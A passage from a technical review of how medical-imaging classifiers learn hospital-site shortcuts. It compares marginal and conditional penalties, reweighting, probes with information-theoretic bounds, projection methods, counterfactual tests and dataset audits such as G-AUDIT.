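Most of the difference disappeared with little added error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then removed almost none of the rest and added more than three times as much error as all the earlier steps together. The high-income rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the floor on error was only about 0.17 at the highest weight. The network's error was well above that even without an adversary, so the floor doesn't predict how much accuracy a given network will lose.

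### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

Features that contain only the true diagnosis, or only the real sign of disease, hold no information about the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis, so a conditional penalty adds nothing to the loss for them.

This makes λ easier to choose. Features that contain both the sign and the hospital have a prediction error of 0.364 bits and a conditional penalty of 0.469 bits, so their loss is 0.364 + 0.469λ. Features that contain only the sign have a loss of 0.722 at every λ, and empty features have a loss of 1. The sign alone therefore gives the lowest loss for any λ above about 0.76, with no upper limit. Under a marginal penalty, it gave the lowest loss only for λ between 0.43 and 1.6, and above that empty features did.

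The change to adversarial training is small. Developers can train a separate site classifier for each diagnosis or give one site classifier the diagnosis as an extra input. *XDEEP-MSI* (Bustos, Payá and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler version in a model that detects microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, in slides of bowel cancer. The instability was present in 34% of patients from one hospital and 7.4% of those from a national research project. The team trained adversaries to recognise the project, the patient and the glass slide, but only on tumours without the instability, so the adversaries could not use the difference in rates.

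The resulting model reached an AUC of 0.90 per patient in cross-validation. All the data came from the same two sources, so this result does not measure performance on data from elsewhere. The procedure also does not constrain the features of tumours that have the instability, which may still differ between the two sources.

### What each condition means for error rates

Marginal independence guarantees that a model calls the same share of patients ill at every site in the training data. Conditional independence guarantees the same sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) at all of those sites. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) calls the second property equalised odds, and *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) expresses it as low conditional mutual information between the features and the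 group, given the label. Both papers study groups of people, but the same mathematics applies to hospitals.

The table compares three models, and each cell gives the figure for A, then for B. The middle model uses the three-valued features above and classifies patients with value 1 or 3 as ill.

| Model | Called ill | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 90% |
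| Best features with marginal independence | 90% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 11% | 60% |
| Sign of disease only | 74% / 26% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 80% |

The middle model meets the marginal condition exactly, yet it misclassifies 800 of the 900 healthy patients at hospital B as ill and makes no mistakes at hospital A. Among patients with the same diagnosis, its features contain 0.269 bits of information about the hospital.

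A positive result can mean different things at different hospitals, even when sensitivity and specificity are the same. At A, 97% of the patients the third model classifies as ill have the disease, compared with 31% at B, because the disease is much rarer at B. Each hospital has to combine the result with its own disease rate. Here the sign multiplies the odds of disease by four when present and divides them by four when absent.

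*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when disease rates differ between sites, features that exactly meet both the marginal and conditional conditions carry no information about the disease. For hospitals A and B, let u be the probability of some feature value in an ill patient and v its probability in a healthy one. By the conditional condition, each is the same at both hospitals. The value's overall frequency is 0.9u + 0.1v at A and 0.1u + 0.9v at B. The marginal condition makes these frequencies equal, so 0.8u = 0.8v, and u = v. Every feature value is then equally common in ill and healthy patients.

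Matsui Smola and Smola also derive a limit for features that meet the conditions approximately. For a yes-or-no prediction, it reads

|sensitivity − false positive rate| ≤ (ε + ρ) / Δ.

Here ε is the difference between the sites' rates of positive predictions, ρ is the larger of the differences in sensitivity and in false positive rate, and Δ is again the difference in disease rates. The model that uses only the sign has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on the left and 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 on the right, so it does as well as the limit allows for its unequal rates of positive predictions. On three non-medical datasets, most models that the researchers trained with existing penalties were well below the limit.

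### Where the conditional penalty fails

A conditional penalty still does harm if the same disease is more advanced at one site, as in the ultrasound referral example. Suppose that 80% of A's ill patients have advanced disease, compared with 20% of B's, and that a good detector finds 95% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 86% at A and 59% at B, even though it ignores the hospital. Fully satisfying the penalty requires these two figures to be equal. If the early cases at B are too faint to detect more often, the detector can only meet this requirement by missing more patients at A.

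Differences in labelling between hospitals cause a related problem, because the penalty compares patients with the same label, who may not have the same disease. If one hospital records every possible pneumonia as a case, its "ill" group will contain more healthy patients than that of a stricter hospital. Features that track the real disease will then differ between the two groups, and the penalty will discourage the model from using them.

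The conditional penalty also depends on the rare patients, the 100 ill ones at B and the 100 healthy ones at A. A training batch of 32 scans contains no ill patient from B about 19% of the time and at most one about half the time. Real collections can have far fewer patients per centre. The Parkinson's data of Souza and colleagues averaged only about 21 ill patients per centre.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that if some sites have only one diagnosis, no method can match the features of patients with the other diagnosis across all sites. In the early COVID-19 collections, the diagnosis determined the source, so H(S|Y) was zero. The mutual information between features and source given the diagnosis can't exceed H(S|Y), so it was also zero, whatever the features contained. No penalty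 can make up for the missing patients. A conditional penalty would have left the shortcut untouched, and a marginal one would have removed the disease signal along with the shortcut.

### Rebalancing removes the conflict

The two conditions conflict because site and diagnosis are linked, and developers can remove that link by weighting the scans before they apply any penalty. Puli and colleagues give each scan the weight p(y) / p(y|s), the overall frequency of its diagnosis divided by the frequency at its own site. In the A and B example, ill patients at A and healthy patients at B get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the others get 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each combination of hospital and diagnosis then counts as 500 patients.

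In the weighted data, I(Y;S) is zero, so perfect disease features satisfy both conditions and the floor under the error rates falls to zero. The sign of disease now appears in half of the weighted scans from each hospital. The identity

I(Z,Y;S) = I(Y;S) + I(Z;S|Y)

gives a further result. Its left side is the information that features and diagnosis together hold about the site, which is never less than I(Z;S). Once I(Y;S) is zero, bringing the conditional penalty to zero also brings the marginal one to zero. The reverse doesn't hold, because features can be independent of the site overall and still differ between sites among the ill and, in the opposite direction, among the healthy.

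Puli and colleagues penalise this joint quantity after reweighting, in a method called NuRD. They keep a penalty because a single feature can mix disease and site. Suppose the brightness of an X-ray region is the sum of a disease effect and a scanner effect. In the weighted data the scanner effect is only noise, so brightness still predicts the disease and a model will use it. Where scanner and disease are linked differently, the same brightness will indicate a different probability of disease.

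One test of NuRD used a real version of the two-hospital example. Among the 12,446 training X-rays, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one public collection (MIMIC) and 90% of the healthy ones from another (CheXpert). The 400 test X-rays had the proportions reversed. NuRD used the outer border of each image in place of a hospital label, because the border shows no lung but carries traces of the equipment. The table gives accuracy, where 50% is chance.

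| Method | New images with the training link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89% | 37% |
| NuRD with reweighting | 75% | 61% |
| NuRD with generated images | 70% | 41% |

Reweighting and the penalty together recovered much of the loss, but 61% is still weak for pneumonia detection, and the images had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The experiment compared NuRD only with ordinary training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the weights.

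Large weights also make training noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 2,000 weighted scans from A and B are equivalent to about 720 unweighted ones. If a hospital has no patients with one of the diagnoses, its weight for that diagnosis is undefined and the method fails, as does the conditional penalty.

### The same limit for split features

Split features, as in MIMM, face the same conflict. If the disease part Z_d determines the diagnosis and the site part Z_s determines the site, the two parts share at least as much information as the diagnosis and the site do:

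I(Z_d;Z_s) ≥ I(Y;S) = 0.531 bits.

Computing Y from one part and S from the other cannot create information that the parts did not already share, so the penalty can reach zero only if at least one part predicts badly.

For A and B it is possible to say how badly. "Ill" goes with hospital A, and "healthy" with B, for 90% of patients. If the diagnosis predictions are wrong for a share e₁ of patients and the site predictions for a share e₂, the two predictions still match in this way for at least 0.9 − e₁ − e₂ of them. If the parts are independent and the network calls half of all patients ill, the predictions match for exactly half. It follows that

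e₁ + e₂ ≥ 0.4.

A network that always recognises the hospital must then misdiagnose at least 40% of patients, the same limit as before. A network can also split the errors between the two tasks, so if the site part gets worse during training, the penalty may be too strong.

The conditional penalty of Funke and colleagues, I(Z_d;Z_s|Y), avoids this limit. A developer can estimate it with MINE by giving the critic the diagnosis and shuffling the site parts only among scans with the same diagnosis. The penalty is then zero for a disease part that contains only the diagnosis, however well the site part captures the site.

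### Is removal futile when the test data look like the training data?

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, studied penalties that make features independent of a patient's group, and their argument applies to sites as well. They define two properties that a developer would want, with Z₀ for the features after ordinary training, Z for the features after penalised training and X for the image:

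- **Effective:** the penalty removes site information that ordinary training would have kept, so in the training data I(S;Z₀) > I(S;Z) = 0.
- **Harmless:** the penalised features keep everything in the image that helps with the diagnosis, so in the test data I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X).

They reach their conclusion in four steps. They use the definition of unbiased data from *No Fair Lunch*, in which site signs add no information once the disease signs are known.

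1. Features that are independent of the site can depend only on the disease signs.
2. Ordinary training produces features independent of the site exactly when the training data are unbiased.
3. An effective penalty therefore implies biased training data, because otherwise there was nothing to remove.
4. A harmless penalty implies unbiased test data, because otherwise the discarded site signs would have helped.

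If the training and test data follow the same distribution, steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. So a penalty can be both effective and harmless only if the test data differ from the training data.

Step 2 assumes that ordinary training keeps only the information that helps to predict the label. Real networks keep more. The Parkinson's classifier of Souza and colleagues, for example, kept some information about the patient's sex. Jones and colleagues accept in their appendix that the assumption can fail when a model is underfitted or has too little data, and that a penalty may then help by ruling out some bad solutions. They doubt that this matters for large networks trained to convergence on large datasets. But many medical datasets have only a few thousand scans, so the exception may matter more in this field than they suggest.

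A more serious problem is that steps 1 and 2 treat disease signs as independent of the site, which is false when disease rates differ between sites. Suppose the scans from A and B show the disease so clearly that knowing the hospital doesn't help diagnose it. The data are then unbiased by the paper's definition, but the features of a perfect disease detector still carry 0.531 bits of information about the hospital, which contradicts step 2. Step 1 also fails, because the three-valued features above are independent of the hospital but depend on the site signs.

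The conclusion still holds, by a shorter argument. If the penalised features are harmless on data like the training data, the probability of disease given those features must equal the probability given the whole image. Because the features are independent of the site, this probability is also independent of the site. A network that keeps only this probability after ordinary training therefore already has features independent of the site, and the penalty has no site information to remove.

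The same difficulty limits marginal penalties more severely when disease rates differ between the training hospitals. Suppose again that the scans show the disease clearly, and that half the patients at each hospital in the test data are ill. Features that preserve diagnostic accuracy on the test data must determine the diagnosis for every kind of patient there. They then determine it in the training data too, where the diagnosis alone gives 0.531 bits of information about the hospital, so they cannot be independent of the hospital there. Test data that differ from the training data are therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for a penalty to be both effective and harmless. The obstacle disappears if the training hospitals have equal disease rates, either naturally or after rebalancing.

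Whether a site's disease rate should count as bias depends on where the model will be used. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues argue that forcing a model to ignore age when predicting the outcome of Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI would make it worse, because age is a real risk factor. A specialist clinic's high disease rate is similarly useful if the model will keep serving that clinic, but it becomes a liability when the model moves to a hospital with a different mix of patients.

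### What happened when the test data did differ

Jones and colleagues also tested the penalties on five medical image collections: CheXpert and MIMIC (chest X-rays), HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs), and PAPILA (images of the retina). Using the same 11 combinations of dataset and patient trait as the relabelling experiment by Jones and Glocker, they compared ordinary training with the adversarial method from *Learning Not to Learn*, which is a marginal penalty, and with a conditional version of it. For each combination, they trained each method five times on the original data and five times on each of three altered versions, for 660 runs in all.

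In each altered version, the training data was damaged for half of the ill patients in one group. Their images were blurred to change the presentation, the patients were deleted to change the prevalence, or they were relabelled as healthy to change the annotation. The test data was not altered.

On the original data, where the training and test sets came from the same distribution, the marginal penalty lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all 11 combinations, as the futility result predicts.

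On the altered data, the penalty raised accuracy for the damaged group after the change in presentation, in datasets where a classifier could easily recognise the group from the image. It helped little after the changes in prevalence and annotation. The weak prevalence result fits the argument above, since deleting ill patients makes the disease rates unequal. That argument doesn't explain the annotation result, because relabelling leaves the real disease rates unchanged.

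In every version, the penalty's effect depended on how easily the group could be recognised. Jones and Glocker report AUCs for classifiers trained to identify the group, ranging from 0.642 for sex in the retinal images to 0.986 for sex in the MIMIC X-rays. Across the three kinds of damage together, there was a statistically significant association between a higher AUC and a larger advantage for the penalty over ordinary training. When the group was easy to identify, the penalty helped the damaged group without harming the other. When it was hard to identify, the penalty substantially reduced accuracy for both, perhaps because the group signs were so entangled with the disease signs that removing one damaged the other.

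Hospitals are usually easy to recognise, so these results are more encouraging for site penalties than for penalties on hard-to-recognise groups. However, none of the groups in the experiment was a hospital, and all the damage was artificial. The conditional penalty followed the same trends as the marginal one, but the team gave it a weight of only 0.05, compared with 1.0 for the marginal penalty, and used one setting for all the datasets.

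## How can one check whether site information is gone?

Features can still contain site information when the penalty is low at the end of training. The adversary's error and MINE's estimate both give lower bounds on the mutual information between features and site, and the upper bound that Moyer's group minimises contains a term that nobody can calculate for real scans. Developers therefore have to examine the finished network. They can test whether its features still identify the site and whether its predictions depend on the site. The results can differ because the features may contain site information that the network doesn't use in its predictions.

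### Training a probe

A probe tests the features. It takes four steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run every scan through it and store the features with the site label.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the site from the features of some of the patients.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining patients.

All scans from one patient have to be on the same side of the probe's train/test split. Otherwise the probe can match a test scan to the same patient's training scans and predict the same hospital, which raises its accuracy even if the features contain no site information that generalises to new patients.

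The probe's accuracy must also be compared with a baseline. If 90% of the scans come from one of two hospitals, a probe that always names that hospital is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies at each site, is only 50%. The same measure works for other attributes. Souza and colleagues, for example, found that their sex probe was right for 92% of men and 45% of women. In a test set with 65% men, its overall accuracy was 75%, 10 points above what always answering "male" would give. Its balanced accuracy was about 69%, 19 points above the 50% baseline, which is a clearer sign that the features carried information about sex.

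The right baseline also depends on the penalty. In the pool from hospitals A and B, features that contain only the true diagnosis let a probe predict the correct hospital for 90% of patients. A marginal penalty forbids this, but a conditional penalty allows it. To check a conditional penalty, developers have to train and test the probe separately on the ill and the healthy. For these features, the probe's balanced accuracy would be 50% in both groups.

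### From accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality converts a probe's accuracy into a minimum amount of information. If the probe is wrong for a share e of scans from K sites, then

H(S|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Someone who knows the probe's guess can still be unsure about two things. One is whether the guess is right, which accounts for at most h(e) bits. The other, when the guess is wrong, is which of the remaining K − 1 sites is correct.

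With two sites, a wrong guess leaves only one alternative, so the second term is zero. If the sites are also equally common, H(S) is 1 bit, and

I(Z;S) ≥ 1 − h(e).

If no classifier could beat the probe, its error rate e also gives an upper limit on I(Z;S). When the less likely hospital has probability q given a scan's features, the best classifier is wrong with probability q, and the remaining uncertainty h(q) is at least 2q. Averaged over all scans, q equals e, so I(Z;S) ≤ 1 − 2e. The table applies both limits to several accuracies, including 98.9% and 85.0%, which come from a chest X-ray study covered under the question of new hospitals.

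| Probe accuracy | Information about the site, at least | At most, if no classifier could do better |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 0.91 bits | 0.98 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 85.0% | 0.39 bits | 0.70 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

An accuracy of 85.0% therefore means that knowing the features removes at least 39% of the original uncertainty about the hospital. The middle column holds for any probe, apart from sampling error in its measured accuracy. The last column depends on an assumption that nobody can verify. Without that assumption, a probe at chance shows only that the features carry at least zero information about the hospital, which is true of all features.

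### Choosing the probe

Most probes are linear, usually logistic regression, and compute a weighted sum of the features for each site. In the earlier example of two features whose signs match at hospital A and differ at hospital B, a linear probe does no better than chance, while a small neural network can identify the hospital every time. A developer who tried only the linear probe would wrongly conclude that the site information was gone.

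Rahbar cites research on language models showing that a flexible probe can learn a task by itself, so its success is weak evidence that the model has learned the task. This matters much less when checking for site information, because if a probe identifies the hospital of new patients, the features hold that information, however much the probe had to learn. Flexible probes do need more data, and with a few hundred scans a neural network may score below logistic regression. It is safest to try several kinds of probe and judge the features by the most successful.

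The probe should also be new, because Moyer's census experiment showed that one adversary may recover information that another cannot. Training the old adversary for longer is a weaker test, because it starts from weights that the features were trained against.

### What a few thousand scans can establish

For the split features of MIMM, developers would like to measure the information shared by two lists of continuous numbers. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any such measurement. They considered every method that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. With at least 50 samples, the bound it returns will, with a probability of at least 96%, be no higher than

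2 ln N + 5

nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For 2,000 scans this is about 29 bits, and doubling the number of scans adds only 2 more.

MINE's formula has a tighter limit, for which McAllester and Stratos give an informal argument. The formula subtracts the logarithm of an average of 2ᵀ over shuffled pairs, where T is the critic's score. Suppose the critic scores every real pair in the sample F and every shuffled pair 0, so the estimate is F. A type of shuffled pair that turns up on average once in N draws has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from a sample of N. If the critic would also score this type F, the true average is at least 2ᶠ/N, and the formula's true value may be no more than log₂ N. A bound that must hold 99% of the time has to allow for this, so it can't exceed log₂ N, which is 11 bits for 2,000 scans and 5 bits for a batch of 32.

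McAllester and Stratos also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof of how many samples MINE needs. The proof applies an inequality for averages of bounded variables as if the variable were the critic's score, but the variable is the exponential of that score. The corrected guarantee depends exponentially on the range of scores the critic can give. The modest sample sizes in the original theorem, which already offered little reassurance for medical datasets, are therefore unproven.

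The limit matters much less for a site label, because features can't hold more information about the site than the site's entropy. That entropy is 1 bit for two equally common hospitals and 5.4 bits for 41, well below 29 bits. The information shared by the two halves of split features isn't limited in this way. If both halves encode the anatomy in detail, they may share far more information than any trustworthy lower bound could show.

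McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies, each measured by a model's cross-entropy. In general, this gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. For site labels, however, counting the scans from each site gives the label entropy H(S) almost exactly, so only the cross-entropy of a site probe needs measuring. Subtracting it from H(S) gives the same lower bound that adversarial training uses, but computed with a new classifier.

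Showing that the information is zero is harder than showing that it is large. Suppose that the features can take 10¹⁵ combinations of values, as in the earlier example with 15 features. In one dataset, each combination belongs to one hospital, chosen at random, so the features always identify the hospital. In another, features and hospital are unrelated. A sample of 2,000 scans from either dataset will almost certainly not contain any combination twice, so the two samples look alike and no test can reliably tell the datasets apart. Real networks are unlikely to encode the site in such a scrambled way, so if several good probes fail, that is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that little usable information remains.

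### Site in the scan before any training

A successful probe does not show where the site information came from. The network may have learned to recognise sites, its architecture may pass the information on without any learning, or the site may be obvious from the scan without a network. Rahbar distinguished between these possibilities using brain MRI from ABIDE-I (546 people at six sites) and ABIDE-II. The main comparison used six ABIDE-II sites, none of which were among the six from ABIDE-I.

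The study compared three copies of the SwinUNETR network. The first learned from about 41,000 brain scans in UK Biobank and the second from CT scans, both without labels. The third was untrained, with random weights. Rahbar froze all three, averaged the output of each of their five stages over the image, and trained logistic regression on 70% of the people. The score is balanced accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the averages over 50 random splits for the deepest stage.

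| Network | Site score, ABIDE-I | Site score, ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain MRI | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained on CT | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Untrained | 0.96 | 0.88 |

A score of 0.95 with six sites means a balanced accuracy of about 96%. By Fano's inequality, if the six sites are weighted equally, the features hold at least 2.2 of the 2.6 bits needed to identify the site. Sex, age and autism diagnosis were much harder to predict, with no score above 0.41 at any stage on ABIDE-I.

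The untrained network did as well as the pretrained ones, and untrained networks of two other designs scored 0.92 and 0.99 on ABIDE-I. Rahbar then left out the network and shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 points. Logistic regression on those 1,728 numbers predicted site with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.33 for sex.

Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features left at least 95% of the site score in the deep layers, so recorded differences between the people at different sites explain little of it. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, might explain more. Using 4.6 times as many image points made almost no difference.

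Rahbar preprocessed the scans very little, without removing the skull, correcting uneven brightness or aligning the brains to a template. These steps might have made the site harder to identify from the thumbnail, but they probably wouldn't have hidden it, since Souza and colleagues found that networks could still identify the centre from brain shape alone. Functional MRI gave a similar but weaker result. Correlations in activity between brain regions predicted site with a score of 0.81. After five untrained layers the score was still 0.36, but the information about age was gone.

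For every probe of a brain foundation model, Rahbar recommends running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input as controls. In a study of a site penalty, these controls show how much site information would reach the features without any learning. They also suggest that better training data alone won't keep site information out of the features. Developers have to remove it deliberately or change the input scans.

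The study also shows that a single split of the data can mislead. Over 50 splits, the diagnosis probe's second-stage scores with the brain-pretrained and untrained networks differed by 0.023 on average, but in one split they were 0.241 and 0.084, respectively. If a site probe's score falls by a few points after a penalty, the test needs the same repetition before the fall can count as evidence that the penalty worked. Rahbar ran the thumbnail test and several other controls on only one split, where the site score can vary by 0.03 to 0.05.

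### Projecting site out of the features

If a network is already frozen, developers can't add a penalty to its training, but they can edit its output. Iterative null-space projection starts by training a linear site classifier, whose weights define a direction in the space of features. It then removes each scan's component along that direction. For weights w and features z,

z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w.

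If the classifier's weights are w = (3, 4) and a scan's features are z = (2, 1), then w·z is 10 and w·w is 25, so the method subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) from z and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum 3 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.6) is now zero, as it is for every other scan, so this classifier can no longer use it to tell the sites apart. A new classifier may still find site information in another direction, so the method repeats the training and the subtraction. Rahbar tried up to 12 rounds. With six sites, the classifier has one set of weights for each site, and every round removes the directions of all six sets.

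At the deepest stage, the projection reduced the site score from 0.94 to 0.066. ComBat, a standard harmonisation method that gives each feature the same average and spread at every site, reduced it to zero. Both methods make linear adjustments, so a more flexible probe might still find site information despite these low scores.

Removing site information neither measurably harmed nor significantly improved predictions of a single label at sites left out of training. Balanced accuracy for sex was 0.580 without removal, 0.616 with ComBat and 0.626 with projection. For autism diagnosis, which is linked to site in these data, ComBat did better because it can keep variation associated with the diagnosis while adjusting the rest.

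The loss in performance was much larger for segmentation. Rahbar trained a decoder for this task on scans from two sites and tested it on four others, measuring Dice overlap. Dice overlap is 1 when the predicted regions match the reference exactly.

| Directions removed | Dice overlap at new sites |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Site directions, deepest stage only | 0.84 |
| Site directions, all five stages | 0.18 |
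| The same number of random directions, all five stages | 0.83 |

The random directions show that having fewer dimensions doesn't by itself explain the damage. Rahbar concludes that the directions carrying site also carry anatomy. Scores fell relatively little for the outer layer of the brain, from 0.83 to 0.65, but fell from 0.88 to 0.04 for the thalamus, deep inside. However, the decoder had learned to use the full features before the projection removed part of them. A decoder trained afterwards might recover some of the loss, so the experiment is better evidence that this decoder depended on those directions than that the anatomy was gone. The reference labels also came from another program, SynthSeg, not from human tracing.

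In the first row of the table, the decoder segmented well at sites it had never seen, scoring 0.84, even though a probe could easily identify the site from the features the decoder used.

### Testing whether the prediction uses site

To find out whether a prediction depends on the site, researchers have to change the site while keeping the disease the same. They can't rescan every patient at another hospital, so they use a generative model to estimate what the scan or its features would have been there. This estimate is called a counterfactual.

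Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, tested whether a Parkinson's classifier used site and sex, with MRI scans of 426 patients and 409 healthy people from nine sites. They used a generative model to remove the effect of one attribute at a time from the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. Removing the effect of site lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing the effect of sex changed it by only 0.004. Souza and colleagues could predict sex from the features of a similar Parkinson's classifier, so sex is a good example of information that a network can carry without using.

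The drop of 0.09 is more than a third of the classifier's margin over chance. How much of the drop came from a shortcut depends on how well the generative model separates site from disease. If some sites recruited sicker patients, removing the effect of site could also remove real signs of Parkinson's, and the test would overstate the classifier's reliance on site.

Other tests of this kind change the image instead of the features. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image generator to flip a suspected shortcut in every test image and measures how much a classifier's confidence changes. To check the test, the researchers trained classifiers on three datasets that differed in how strongly the shortcut was linked to the label. If the test works, confidence should change more for the more biased classifiers. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*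 (2025) combines generated images with a statistical hypothesis test, and reports results on chest X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC that agree closely with a formal definition of counterfactual fairness.

A less demanding approach compares which image regions models rely on. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train two models in addition to the one under examination: a diagnostic model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the suspected attribute. They rank image regions by how much each model relies on them. If the examined model's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's more than the balanced model's, it is probably using the attribute. In their experiments, the resemblance varied with the strength of the link between the attribute and the label in the training data. But the evidence is correlational, and the method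 needs enough patients who don't fit that link to train the balanced model. Their medical experiments tested for reliance on sex, not site.

On real scans, none of these methods can be checked against a known right answer. MIDAS's *Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data* describes SIMBA, a tool that generates artificial brain MRI with shortcuts that the researchers control. Since they know which shortcuts they added, they can see whether a correction removes a shortcut or only keeps the test from detecting it.

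### Balanced and inverted test sets

Balanced and inverted test sets do not need a generative model, because they change the mix of patients instead of the scans. Researchers can also add an artificial cue to the images. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) describes a test set where each artificial marker appears on images of the opposite class from the one it appeared with in training.

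For hospitals A and B, the results on all these sets come from two numbers. Let a be the model's accuracy on typical patients (ill at A or healthy at B) and b its accuracy on unusual ones (healthy at A or ill at B). Then

- accuracy on an ordinary test set = 0.9a + 0.1b,
- accuracy on a balanced set = 0.5a + 0.5b,
- accuracy on an inverted set = 0.1a + 0.9b.

A model with a = 90% and b = 60% would score 87%, 75% and 63%. Developers who have only an ordinary test set can therefore estimate the other two scores by measuring a and b separately. These estimates can be imprecise because an ordinary test set contains few unusual patients. A set of 200 scans has about 20, so a measured b of 60% is compatible with a true value from about 40% to 80%.

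A gap between a and b doesn't always mean that the model uses the site. The detector in the earlier example, which misses more of B's patients because their disease is less advanced, would do worse on an inverted set without using any shortcut. Without a gap, the features may still contain site information that the diagnosis layer doesn't use, and retraining that layer later on other data could bring the shortcut back.

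### Auditing the dataset first

Probes and counterfactuals need a trained model. G-AUDIT, a tool built by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examines the training data instead. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the publication of the paper on G-AUDIT in the journal npj Digital Medicine in July 2026. An earlier version, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

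For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the scan, G-AUDIT calculates two quantities:

- **Utility** is the mutual information between the attribute and the diagnosis, scaled to run from 0 to 1 and adjusted for chance. It needs only the records, not the images.
- **Detectability** is the mutual information between the attribute and a network's prediction of it from the image. The network always makes its prediction for images that it did not train on.

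These correspond to the two conditions under which site affects a prediction, so an attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. In a scan, the disease usually causes the appearance of the image, so an image could reveal the attribute merely by showing the disease. Drenkow and colleagues deal with this by training a separate network for each diagnosis, and a probe needs the same step under a conditional penalty.

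They applied the tool to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A photograph's height and width are unrelated to cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic it came from. The network could infer the original dimensions even though the team had resized every image to the same size. ICT&health gives a simplified example with two clinics. One treats high-risk patients, uses its own camera and often places a ruler beside the lesion. The other is a general practice with far fewer cancers.

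A utility as small as 0.05 corresponds to a marker that agrees with the diagnosis about 63% of the time, if the marker's two values are equally common and the diagnosis is balanced. Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial marker to the images, trained models at different levels of agreement between marker and diagnosis, and tested them on images where the marker always contradicted the diagnosis. When the artificial marker's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because the artificial marker is perfectly visible and the test reverses its relationship to the diagnosis.

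Detectability also appears to predict what information a trained model will encode. On 34,386 intensive-care records, its rank correlation with the results of probing the frozen layers of a model that predicted death ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across six types of detector.

Like a split-feature penalty, the audit covers only recorded attributes. It also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate risk factors, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the disease. Neither quantity involves the finished model, so a site penalty doesn't change either one. Developers can use the audit to choose which attributes to penalise and probe for, but they need the other tests to find out whether the penalty worked.

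## Does the penalty do better than simpler remedies?

When researchers built a strong link between the diagnosis and one known confounder, the best mutual-information penalty performed about as well as rebalancing, which needs no extra network and far less computing time. The penalty removed more of the confounder from the features, however. Few comparisons have used the site itself as the confounder, and most of them show small or inconsistent gains from any remedy.

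### Rebalancing

Developers can break the link between site and diagnosis by resampling or reweighting the training data. For hospitals A and B, undersampling keeps 100 scans for each combination of hospital and diagnosis, or 400 of the 2,000 scans. Oversampling uses each of the 100 scans of ill patients from B and the 100 scans of healthy patients from A nine times, for a total of 3,600. Reweighting, which Puli and colleagues used, counts each rare scan nine times as heavily as a common one.

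Oversampling and reweighting keep all the data, but half of what the network learns from comes from the same 200 people, and a large network may memorise them. Oversampling before splitting the data can also put copies of the same scan in both the training and validation sets.

Two related methods adjust the weights during training. GroupDRO puts the most weight on the group that currently has the highest error. Just Train Twice needs no confounder labels, because it trains one network and then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tested both on chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. They added faint random noise to the images to imitate the trace a scanner leaves, and linked it to the diagnosis with a strength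 of 95%.

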